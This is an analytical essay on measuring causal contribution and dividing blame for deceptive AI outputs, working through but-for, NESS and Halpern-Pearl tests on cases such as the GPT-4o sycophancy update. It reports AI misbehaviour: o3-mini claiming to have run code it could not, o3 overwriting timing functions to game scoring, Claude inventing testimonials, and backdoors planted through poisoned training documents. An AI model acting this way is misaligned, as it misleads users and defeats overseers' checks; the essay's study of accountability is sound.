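# Measuring causal contribution to divide blame for deceptive AI outputs

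## What is being divided, and among whom

When an AI system tells someone something false, many people and organisations have usually contributed. Causal attribution is the attempt to measure how much each contributed. One method is the NESS test, devised by legal scholars, which counts an action as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Computer scientists have proposed numerical degrees of responsibility and of blame. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a rule for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. Machine-learning researchers have developed training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affected a model's behaviour. Whether any of these methods can divide the blame for a deceptive output depends partly on how companies build AI systems and partly on what blame requires.

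### One answer and its makers

In 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps (its "chain of thought") before it answers. Halstead and Westover asked it for the result of a piece of code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They present the exchange as an example of a model claiming to have done a task it could not do. A user who trusts such an answer is left with a false belief about where the result came from, and quite possibly a wrong result.

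The history of an answer like this begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the internet, as Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, and a growing part of it is synthetic data that other models wrote. OpenAI said the pre-training data for its earlier o1 models included both public and proprietary material. The contributors at this stage therefore include millions of authors who never heard of the model, firms that supply private data, and the engineers who decide which data to use.

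Post-training then uses examples, preferences and rewards to shape how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, annotators (people or, increasingly, other AI systems) write good answers for the model to copy. Raters then choose the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices and scores new answers accordingly. A rater who cannot check a long calculation may well prefer the answer that says the calculation is done. Engineers also design rewards that don't depend on raters, such as a point for each correct solution to a mathematics problem. A reward based only on the final answer gives no credit for an honest admission of failure. Halstead and Westover suspect a different part of post-training, deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a model to reason about its safety policies before responding. They also list rival explanations and experiments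 that might distinguish between them.

Evaluators, who test a model before release, contribute by what they look for and what they let pass. For o3 and o4-mini, two close relatives of o3-mini, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and concluded that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A false claim to have run code falls into none of those categories. An outside institute, METR, also tested o3 for three weeks. The Decoder reported that METR found reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task, in about 1–2% of test cases. In one case, o3 overwrote Python's timing functions so that its code appeared to run faster than it did. Evaluators' power to stop a model varies. For GPT-6 Astra, in 2026, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block the model before even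 internal use.

Someone then decides to release the model and chooses how. A developer can monitor the model and correct it later if it keeps the model behind its own interface, but not if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The last contributors are the deployers, the businesses that build products on the model. They can usually edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. A deployer that tells a customer-service bot never to admit that it cannot help also contributes to any deception that results.

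Any of these people, organisations and decisions may count as a contributor, and so may a single training example. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning blame among so many contributors the problem of many hands.

### What counts as deceptive

For the purpose of dividing blame among the humans upstream, a deceptive output is one that leads a user to a false belief, whether or not the system intends anything. This definition avoids having to establish intent, which can be difficult. Halstead and Westover point out that when a model without a visible chain of thought claims to have done something it has not, it can be hard to know whether to call the failure hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user, or deliberate deception. They think a reasoning model's chain of thought often shows that the deception was intentional. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes emails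 in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and usage figures. Under this definition, a recipient who believed them was deceived, whatever was going on inside the model. The definition also includes plain errors that users believe, but excludes lies that nobody believes.

Researchers seldom measure deception in exactly this sense. They more often measure sycophancy, harmful advice, or a response that they planted in the training data. A sycophantic answer may flatter someone without misinforming them, and a planted phrase may be meaningless. These experiments are evidence about how causes combine in training, but only some of the outputs they count are deceptive.

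### Cause, responsibility, blame and compensation

The weakest sense in which something can be responsible for an outcome is that it caused it, as a storm can. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate this causal sense from the others. In the paper's account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they were a cause of it, acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. It is then fair to ask them for their reasons. To be blameworthy, they must also have fallen short of a duty or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect. Someone whose old forum post taught a model a falsehood fails the foresight condition. A rater following a strict rulebook may fail the condition of acting voluntarily and without undue pressure.

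Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor caused the death, but perhaps he should not be blamed if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, though a court may care more about what he ought to have known. Halpern also imagines a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. Only that marksman causes the prisoner's death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth, because Halpern bases blame on what an agent had reason to expect when acting.

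Whether someone owes compensation is a further question, which depends on conditions set by law. In negligence, the defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the careless part of the defendant's conduct must have caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer who negligently releases an AI sales agent, which malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. Under existing doctrine, the developer would owe nothing in negligence, because the law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. He thinks courts should widen the duty. The law can also require compensation from someone who did not commit the wrong, as when vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs.

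A causal measure is therefore at most one input to judgments of responsibility, blame and compensation. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability (with a caveat for vicarious liability) and for moral responsibility, but sufficient for neither. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* describes a common philosophical view that people can share responsibility for what a group does without being causally involved, and cites Christopher Kutz's theory of complicity as probably the best-known version. If that view is right, even a perfect causal measure would leave out some of the responsible people.

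### The but-for test and its failures

The oldest test for a cause is the but-for test, which says that X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. Lagnado and Gerstenberg open *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* with a council election in Walton, Kentucky, in which Robert McDonald and Olivia Ballou tied on 669 votes each. McDonald's wife had called him ten minutes before the polls closed to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. Had she voted for him, there would have been no tie, so her absence was a but-for cause of it, although McDonald did not blame her. The vote of each of Ballou's 669 supporters was also a but-for cause of the tie.

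The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs, which is called overdetermination. Halpern considers a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. The candidate would still have won if any one supporter had not voted, so by the but-for test no individual voter caused the win. The same thing can easily happen with training data. A model trained on a thousand documents containing the same false claim would very probably have learned it from 999.

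The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the outcome before a backup can act. Suppose someone switches off the hall light at 10:59, and a timer would have switched it off at 11:00. At 11:05 the hall would have been dark without her, so the test doesn't count her action as a cause of the darkness, even though she switched off the light and the timer did nothing.

### A fire with two sparks

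Arguments about such cases go round in circles unless people agree on what would have happened otherwise. A structural model is a way of writing that down: a set of variables, with equations that give the result of changing any one of them. In Halpern's standard example the two possible sparks are lightning (L) and a match that an arsonist drops (M), and F stands for a forest fire. Each variable is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either spark is enough, the equation is

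F = max(L, M).

If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it becomes

F = min(L, M).

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The sparks set the value of F, and a fire that starts some other way does not put a match in anyone's hand. To find out what would have happened without the match, one replaces whatever equation normally governs M with M = 0, leaves the other equations alone and solves again. Halpern calls such a change an intervention. Applied to a day on which both sparks occurred, it gives these results:

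| | Fire with both sparks | Fire without lightning | Fire without match | But-for effect of each spark | Sum of the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (max) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed (min) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The answers depend on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern points out that smoking cannot be a cause of anyone's lung cancer in a model with no variable for smoking. Likewise, if a causal model of the o3-mini answer includes the training data and the raters but omits the system prompt, no deployer can be identified as a cause. Preemption also requires extra variables. In both the hall light and fire examples, either factor alone is enough to produce the outcome, so the model can distinguish the woman's role from the timer's only if it has a further variable for whether the light was still on when the timer clicked. Halpern considers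 this dependence on the model an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better describes the world. That question is often easy to answer for a fire, but it accounts for much of the difficulty with a training run that has millions of examples.

### What to ask of a measure

A measure for dividing blame should identify every real contributor, assign shares that add up to the whole, and be computable from evidence that someone could realistically obtain.

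The but-for test can miss contributors when either of two causes would have been enough alone. This matters because people tend to blame whoever is most visible. Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, and she alone carried liability. Uber settled the family's civil case out of court, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues argue that focusing on the person nearest the accident can hide upstream failures, such as a poor safety culture or missing safeguards in the vehicle. A measure that overlooks upstream causes would appear to support blaming only that person.

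In the table, the but-for effects sum to 0 for one fire and 2 for the other, though each case has exactly one fire to account for. Requiring shares to add up to the whole makes sense for money, since a victim has lost a definite sum and a court should not collect it twice. The requirement is less clearly justified for blame. Two people who plan a fraud together do not each become half as guilty because the other took part. A method whose shares always total 100% may be right for splitting a bill but a poor guide to how much condemnation anyone deserves.

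Large AI systems make the demand for obtainable evidence the hardest to meet. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) apply the but-for question to whole training stages, asking how the final model would have behaved without the updates from a given stage. Answering this directly means retraining the model without that stage. They instead estimate the answer from a record of the original run by calculating how each update's effect carries forward through later updates. To check the estimates, they retrained small models. The estimates and the retraining results had an average correlation of about 0.95 on handwritten digits. On photographs of faces, the average correlation was 0.55 for the first of three stages, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third.

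That rise fits their mathematical bound on the error, which grows exponentially with the number of training steps remaining, so early stages are the hardest to judge. The pattern was not universal (on chest X-rays the last stage had the lowest correlation, 0.74), but it is a problem for tracing a falsehood back to pre-training. Because the score estimates a but-for effect, it also has the problem of overdetermination. If two stages taught the same habit, skipping only one of them may change nothing.

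Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work on large models. It also assumes a full record of the training run, including the optimiser's internal state at each step, which in most cases only the developer could have. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued already gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose their models' risks, partly because what they find may help a plaintiff prove causation. The developer may therefore be both the party best able to compute a contributor's share and the one with the most to lose from the result.

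## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the NESS test

### What OpenAI reported

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to roll the update back. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement from the same week, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The incident only approximates a case of deceptive output, because telling a user that a bad plan is good creates a false belief, but stoking a user's anger may not. It is still a useful case because OpenAI named several causes and explained how it thought they had combined.

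The update combined several post-training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations) and fresher data, along with others that OpenAI did not name. The company normally tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

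OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the deployment process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

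OpenAI published no measurements of how sycophantic the model became with each change alone or with any two together. Any equation for how the changes combined is therefore a hypothesis, and an equation with only the three named changes also assumes that the unnamed ones did not matter.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Wright, G'sell and Ferey (2016), in their *Introduction* to a law-review symposium on causation, distinguish three senses in which a cause can be necessary. In the strict sense, the outcome can never occur without the cause. In the strong sense, which is the but-for test, the outcome would not have occurred on the particular occasion without the cause. The weak sense, which is the NESS test, requires only that some set of existing conditions was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without the cause.

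The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated the idea in 1959, and the law professor Richard Wright developed and popularized it in the 1980s. The philosopher J.L. Mackie arrived at a very similar idea, the INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. The set is unnecessary because some other set might have produced the same result. Mackie's original version excluded overdetermined outcomes, but he later dropped that restriction.

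Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, explain the NESS test with three people walking in the woods who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. It takes two people to lift the trunk, and all three lift. Any two could have managed without the third, so by the but-for test none of them caused the rescue. Under the NESS test, a walker is a cause if they are a necessary member of a group sufficient to lift the trunk. Any pair of walkers is sufficient, and both members of the pair are necessary to it, so all three walkers are causes of the rescue.

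The conditions in the set must actually have held. Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, imagine a Ms Borgia who serves Giovanni poisoned mushrooms and poisoned wine, either of which would kill him. He has both and dies, and his drinking the wine is one of the causes. If she had forgotten to poison the wine, his drinking it would not have been a cause, because the set would have been missing a condition, the poison in the wine.

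Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the test. Under the weak NESS test, a contribution is a cause if it belongs to a sufficient set of actual conditions that would not have been sufficient without it. The strong NESS test also requires every other member of the set to be necessary for its sufficiency. Suppose a child was picking up twigs while the walkers lifted. Two walkers and the child form a sufficient set to which each walker is necessary, so the set passes the weak test, but it fails the strong one because the child is unnecessary. The two versions still identify the same causes (both walkers, but not the child), because one can always remove the superfluous members and keep the contribution in question. Their results differ only when one counts the sets that pass each test.

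### Three hypotheses about the update

Let F, M and D equal 1 if the update included the changes to feedback, memory and data, and let S equal 1 if the resulting model was noticeably more sycophantic. All three changes went in and the model became sycophantic, so all four variables were in fact 1. Here are three simple rules that would produce that result:

- The all-three rule: S = 1 only if F, M and D are all 1.
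- The any-two rule: S = 1 if F + M + D is at least 2.
- The weighted rule: S = 1 if 2F + M + D is at least 3.

The weighted rule reflects OpenAI's suggestion that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Under every rule, no single change can produce sycophancy by itself, which fits the report that each change had looked harmless individually.

| Rule | Sufficient sets | But-for causes | NESS causes |
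|---|---|---|---|
| All three | {F, M, D} | F, M, D | F, M, D |
| Any two | {F, M}, {F, D}, {M, D}, {F, M, D} | none | F, M, D |
| Weighted | {F, M}, {F, D}, {F, M, D} | F | F, M, D |

If the any-two rule is right, the engineers behind each change could truthfully say that the model would have been just as sycophantic without their work. If the weighted rule is right, the engineers responsible for memory could still say this because of the data change, and those responsible for data could say it because of the memory change. The NESS test identifies all three changes as causes under either rule, which is its main advantage over the but-for test.

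Three more training runs, each leaving out one change, would distinguish between these rules. Under the all-three rule, leaving out any one change would prevent the sycophancy. Under the any-two rule, no single omission would prevent it, and under the weighted rule, only leaving out feedback would. Without these runs, the NESS test can support the conclusion that all three changes contributed only by assuming that one of these rules, or something like them, is correct. If memory had no effect, it would be like the child with the twigs.

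### Counting the sets

The NESS test gives a yes or no, so it cannot express the thought that feedback did more than memory. Braham and van Hees accept that being necessary to a particular set has no degrees, but they point out that a contribution may be necessary to more sets or fewer. Their index counts the sufficient sets in which each contribution is necessary, then divides by the total so that the shares add up to 1. For the weighted rule the count goes as follows:

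| Sufficient set | Combined weight | Changes necessary to it |
|---|---|---|
| {F, M} | 3 | F, M |
| {F, D} | 3 | F, D |
| {F, M, D} | 4 | F |

The full set of three still reaches the threshold if either memory or data is removed, so only feedback is necessary in it. Feedback therefore scores 3, while memory and data score 1 each, and the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The strong NESS test excludes the full set because it is not minimal, so the scores become 2, 1 and 1, and the shares 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

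Braham and van Hees prefer the count based on the weak test, and they support it with the example of a five-member committee. A proposal passes if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote for it. Member 1 belongs to only one minimal set, which contains just her own vote. Each of the others belongs to three minimal sets, one for each pair of the remaining three members. The strong test counts only minimal sets, so it gives member 1 a share of 1/13 and the others 3/13 each, although only she can pass the proposal alone. The weak test also counts the larger sets in which her vote is still decisive, and gives her 11/23 and the others 3/23 each. This is a good reason to reject the minimal count in general. It matters less for the weighted rule, where feedback ranks first on both counts and only the size of its lead differs.

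The index is a relative of a well-known measure of voting power, the Penrose–Banzhaf index. That measure counts the winning coalitions that a voter could turn into losing ones by leaving, and then expresses the count as a share of the total for all voters. If one treats each actual contribution as a voter and each sufficient set as a winning coalition, the two calculations are the same. The minimal count likewise corresponds to a power index devised by the economist Manfred Holler. (Braham and van Hees considered the Shapley value as well, but doubted that one of its axioms makes sense for causes.)

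The shares therefore do not measure the weight of each change. If feedback had a weight of 10 and the threshold were 11, the sufficient sets would be the same and feedback would still get 3/5. The shares also depend on what counts as one contribution. When contributions differ only in quantity, Braham and van Hees divide them into equal units. In one of their examples, a firm dumps two litres of a toxin into a river, another firm dumps half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill the fish. They divide the toxin into five half-litre units and assign the firms 4/5 and 1/5. Similarly, dividing the feedback change into two units of weight 1 would reduce its share from 3/5 to 1/2. OpenAI's changes differ in kind, which is a reason to leave them whole, but many contributions to training, such as batches of similar documents, differ mainly in size.

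Felsenthal and Machover accept the NESS test but object to starting from shares. Each change gets a share of 1/3 under both the all-three rule and the any-two rule, even though leaving out any one change would have prevented the sycophancy only under the all-three rule. Their alternative divides the number of sufficient sets in which a change is necessary by the total number of sufficient sets, and the results need not add up to a fixed total. Each change scores 1 under the all-three rule and 1/2 under the any-two rule. Under the weighted rule, feedback scores 1, and memory and data score 1/3 each.

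They also show that someone's share can fall when they contribute more. Seven voters hold 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, a proposal needs 11, and everyone votes for it. The largest voter's share is 11/23, or 47.8%. If that voter buys one of the single votes and also casts it for the proposal, the share falls to 17/36, or 47.2%. If the votes were units of toxin, the worst polluter could take over a smaller one, dump the waste of both, and pay a smaller fine. Dividing the votes into single units would remove the paradox, since the largest voter would go from 6/16 to 7/16, but the index would then only equal each voter's proportion of the votes.

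Felsenthal and Machover still think shares may be necessary for dividing a fixed penalty. Their unnormalised measure is better for judging how much a contributor mattered, because it distinguishes a contributor who could have prevented the outcome from one who could not. Both measures treat every combination of contributions as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover defend this assumption as a starting point for people who know nothing more about the voters, but a company with records of its own training decisions knows much more.

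### When one cause gets there first

All of this works by listing contributions and asking which combinations would have been enough. Preemption needs something more, because a contribution can be enough for an outcome and still play no part in it. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, begins with two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Let A1 and A2 stand for the shots and V for the victim's death, so that V = max(A1, A2). Each shot is sufficient, and both are causes by the NESS test. In the next version the first assassin is slightly faster. The victim collapses and so dodges the second bullet. The second assassin plainly did not cause the death, but the equation is true of this case too and cannot separate the two. The model needs variables for the bullets that hit, H1 and H2:

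H1 = A1

H2 = 1 if A2 = 1 and H1 = 0, otherwise 0

V = max(H1, H2)

With these equations, the simplest form of the NESS test, which Beckers calls direct NESS, fails to identify the killer. A set is sufficient only if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. The first shot does not guarantee death, because the victim lives if H1 and H2 are both set to 0. The first hit guarantees death by itself. The shot is therefore never a necessary element of a set sufficient for death. Braham and van Hees's framework cannot represent the problem, because it connects actions to outcomes in a single step.

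Wright's solution was to let causes form chains. The first shot is a NESS cause of the first hit, and the first hit is a NESS cause of the death, so the first shot caused the death. No such chain connects the second shot to the death. But chains also produce causes that nobody would accept. Suppose the first assassin never fires and the second kills the victim. The first assassin's not firing is sufficient for the absence of a first hit. That absence, together with the second shot, is sufficient for the second hit, which is sufficient for the death. By this reasoning, the first assassin caused the death by not shooting.

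The counterfactual NESS test, from *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020), adds a condition to rule this out. There must be a chain from the contribution to the outcome, and there must be some alternative to the contribution that would not have led to the same outcome along that chain or a shorter route through the same variables. If the first assassin doesn't fire, the chain to death runs through two variables, whether the first assassin hits and whether the second does. If the first assassin fires, the chain runs through only the first variable. Not firing is therefore not a cause, because the alternative, firing, also leads to death by a shorter route through the same variables. Firing is a cause, because not firing would have led to death by a route that includes the second variable, which the chain from firing does not include.

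The same structure can arise with a chatbot. A shop might sell headphones that are not waterproof and use a system prompt to tell its chatbot to say they are. A customer asks, gets the false answer and buys a pair. The chatbot's developer had also trained a model prone to sycophantic agreement, meaning it abandons correct answers when users object. Without the shop's instruction, the chatbot would have said that the headphones were not waterproof, the customer would have insisted that they were, and the chatbot would have given in.

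Under the but-for test, the shop's instruction is not a cause, because the customer would have ended up with the same false belief without it. A one-step NESS test counts the instruction and the trained tendency as causes and gives each half. Counterfactual NESS counts only the instruction, which is surely right, since the customer never objected and the tendency never came into play. It also avoids blaming an honest shop. If the shop had given no such instruction and the customer had talked the chatbot into the falsehood, a chain of NESS causes would have run from the absence of a dishonest instruction to the false answer, just as one ran from the assassin who did not shoot, but the added condition in counterfactual NESS blocks that chain.

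The conversation log is enough to answer the question here because it shows that no objection took place. Often there will be no such evidence. If an instruction and a trained tendency both favoured the same words in the same reply, someone would have to look inside the model to find out whether both contributed or one prevented the other from having any effect.

Even if the developer did not cause this falsehood, it may still bear some blame. Braham and van Hees discuss five voters with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, where a harmful proposal needs 51. The first three vote for it. The first two have 55 votes between them, while the first and third have only 50, so the third vote is not a NESS cause of the result. This is a matter of luck, because the third vote would have been a cause if one more voter had joined in. Braham and van Hees suggest that such a person may be blameworthy if the harm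 was foreseeable, and a developer who knowingly releases a model that gives in to any objection is in much the same position.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a different remedy, which keeps the but-for test but allows some other facts to be held fixed while applying it. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) simplified the definition to three conditions. First, the cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, changing the cause must prevent the outcome when some set of other variables is held at their actual values. Third, the cause must be minimal, with no part that could be dropped. For the faster assassin, we hold fixed the fact that the second bullet missed. The victim would then have lived if the first assassin had not fired, so the first shot is a cause. No fact we could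 hold fixed makes the second shot a cause.

The definition handles overdetermination less directly. In the forest fire where either spark was enough, the lightning and the match are a cause only together, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. Under the weighted rule, the feedback change is one cause and memory and data together are another, because removing both memory and data would leave a weight of only 2. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often these parts. If each part counts as a cause, the definition picks out the same contributors as the NESS test under all three rules for the GPT-4o update. Du and Chen (2026) present *Audita*, a system for tracing accidents among teams of AI agents and robots. They report that their test, which builds on Halpern's definition, also coincides with NESS in monotone models of incidents, where adding a contribution can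 never prevent the outcome.

The two approaches can give different answers in other cases. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, a prisoner can die in two ways. B can shoot him if A has loaded B's gun, or C can load his own gun and shoot him. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Loading B's gun had nothing to do with the death. The original Halpern–Pearl definition nevertheless counted it as a cause, but the modified one correctly does not. Beckers changes the example so that C shoots only because B doesn't. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him. The modified definition therefore counts A's loading and B's failure to shoot as a joint cause of the death. By the counterfactual NESS test, A's loading is still not a cause, because there is no sufficient set of actual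 events in which it was necessary.

Something like this could easily happen with training data. One supplier offers a data set that contains a false claim. An engineer rejects it and, only because of that rejection, buys a second supplier's data, which contains the same claim. The model learns the claim. Under the modified definition, the first supplier is part of a cause of the model's falsehoods, although nobody trained on its data.

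The definition can also leave people out. Beckers repeats a case from Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone, they all obey, and any one shot would have been enough. Without the leader's decision nobody would have fired, so he is a cause. Removing one follower's shot changes nothing, and under the definition the followers are not even parts of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable". Contractors could have the same excuse if a company wrote false training examples and ordered them to write more. Counterfactual NESS is better for dividing blame in both cases.

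That does not make it the agreed definition. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, examines seven definitions of causation that Andreas and Günther proposed in seven papers, and argues that the two have changed their minds about what distinguishes ordinary preemption from cases like a railway switch. In Halpern's version of the switch case, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks meet again before the station. If the model has one variable for the track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival. If it has a separate variable for each track, flipping the switch is a cause, unless the modeller adds assumptions about what is normal. The same puzzle arises when a developer changes from one data supplier to another with the same errors. Another difficulty is that the equations above are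 deterministic, whereas language models usually generate their words partly at random. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* lists Beckers's 2025 extension to nondeterministic models among the latest refinements.

### The launch decision and the missing test

Users could receive the more sycophantic GPT-4o only if OpenAI released the update. Let L equal 1 if the company launches. Users get the more sycophantic model only if L and S are both 1. Without the launch, they would have kept the previous version, whichever rule governs S, so the decision to launch passes the but-for test under every hypothesis. That decision is the only one of these contributions whose causal status does not depend on unpublished facts about training.

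Including the launch decision reduces every other share under the weighted rule. There are still three sufficient sets, each with the launch added. The launch and feedback are necessary in all three, and memory and data are necessary in one each. The shares are now 3/8 for the launch, 3/8 for feedback, and 1/8 each for memory and data. Feedback's share was 3/5 before, although nothing about the training has changed. A company could therefore make one team's share look small by listing more of the decisions that the outcome needed. On Felsenthal and Machover's measure, feedback still scores 1, and memory and data still score 1/3 each.

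Equal shares for the launch and the feedback change also don't reflect who had authority. Braham and van Hees describe a junior officer who orders soldiers to execute a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have overruled him, says nothing. Their index gives the order and the silence equal shares. They think the senior officer is clearly more responsible, because he had the authority to prevent the execution.

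OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy was also an omission. It made a difference only if a test would have revealed the problem and OpenAI would have held back the update because of the result. The first condition seems likely, since the change was clear to the company within two days of the full release. The missing test was then a but-for cause of the launch unless managers would have launched despite a bad score.

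The NESS test is stricter, because it can count the failure to run a test as a cause of the launch even if running it would have had no effect by itself. Suppose the model also includes a variable for whether managers were willing to act on a bad score, and they were not. Either the missing test or the managers' unwillingness was enough to let the launch go ahead, so each passes the NESS test, like the two sparks in the forest. Du and Chen's system also models omissions as variables, but it reports separately whether someone had a duty, breached it, and made a difference by doing so. It can therefore find that someone breached a duty and that the breach changed nothing, which would be a fairer description of failing to run a test whose result everyone would have ignored.

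OpenAI's account gives some support to each possibility. The company launched despite its testers' doubts, and it said that its evaluations of hallucination and deception had served more to track progress than to block a launch, so it might have launched despite a poor sycophancy score too. But it also presented the decision as a choice between good measurements and a few people's subjective impressions, so a bad measurement might have changed the decision. After the rollback, it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

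By September 2026 OpenAI was acting that way. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a release planned for October because the model had got worse at two things, including honesty about the actions it had or hadn't taken. If OpenAI had failed to check that model for deception, the omission would very probably have been a but-for cause of the model's release. Nobody outside the company can be nearly as confident that the missing test of April 2025 was a but-for cause of the GPT-4o update's release.

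## Planted documents and the degree of responsibility

OpenAI never published what each change to GPT-4o did on its own, so nobody outside the company knows how many of those changes were needed to cause the sycophancy. Researchers who plant documents in training data can count the causes they introduce. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents among the ordinary ones. They designed the planted documents to teach the models to write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt.

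The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments that models process. In smaller experiments with other behaviours, the number of planted documents also mattered far more than their proportion, though further training on ordinary text weakened the effect somewhat.

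Gibberish is not deceptive, since nobody comes to believe anything false by reading it. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limited the finding to simple planted behaviours with low stakes. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a result closer to deception, in which comments planted in public discussions made models more likely to prefer one answer to another. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the planted answer 55.3% of the time when its training data contained no planted text. The figure rose to 58.3% when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, to 64.8% at 0.01%, and to 73.9% at 0.1%. Later training on example conversations removed much of the effect, especially in larger models.

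That effect grew gradually, but the calculations below treat 250 as a sharp threshold, so that 249 documents never produce the behaviour and 250 always do. This is a simplification even for gibberish. Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250, so the smallest number that works may be well below 250, and it may vary between training runs. Other kinds of damage may not follow the same rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the harm planted text did to a model's predictions of ordinary text depended on the model's size and how far its training had progressed.

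### One over N plus one

Suppose a model's training data contained 500 planted documents. Removing any one of them would have changed nothing, so none passes the but-for test. The NESS test counts all 500 as causes, but it would give the same answer if there had been exactly 250 and every one had been essential. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that separates these cases. A cause's degree of responsibility is

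1/(N + 1),

where N is the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner takes all 11 votes, five other people must switch sides before any one supporter's vote becomes decisive, since the result is then 6–5. Each supporter therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the winner takes only six votes, each supporter's vote is already decisive and each has degree 1.

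The degrees need not add up to 1 or any other fixed total. They add up to 11/6 in the unanimous election and to 6 in the close one. A supporter's degree measures how close the victory came to depending on that supporter, not the supporter's share of the victory. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Under the weighted rule for the GPT-4o update, the model became sycophantic if the feedback change, counted twice, plus the memory and data changes came to at least 3. Leaving out the feedback change would have prevented the sycophancy, so it has degree 1. The memory and data changes each become decisive only when the other is removed, so each has degree 1/2. The three degrees add up to 2. Adding the launch decision to the causal model leaves them unchanged, although it cut feedback's share on Braham and van Hees's index from 3/5 to 3/8. A company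 therefore can't reduce one team's degree by listing more decisions that were also necessary.

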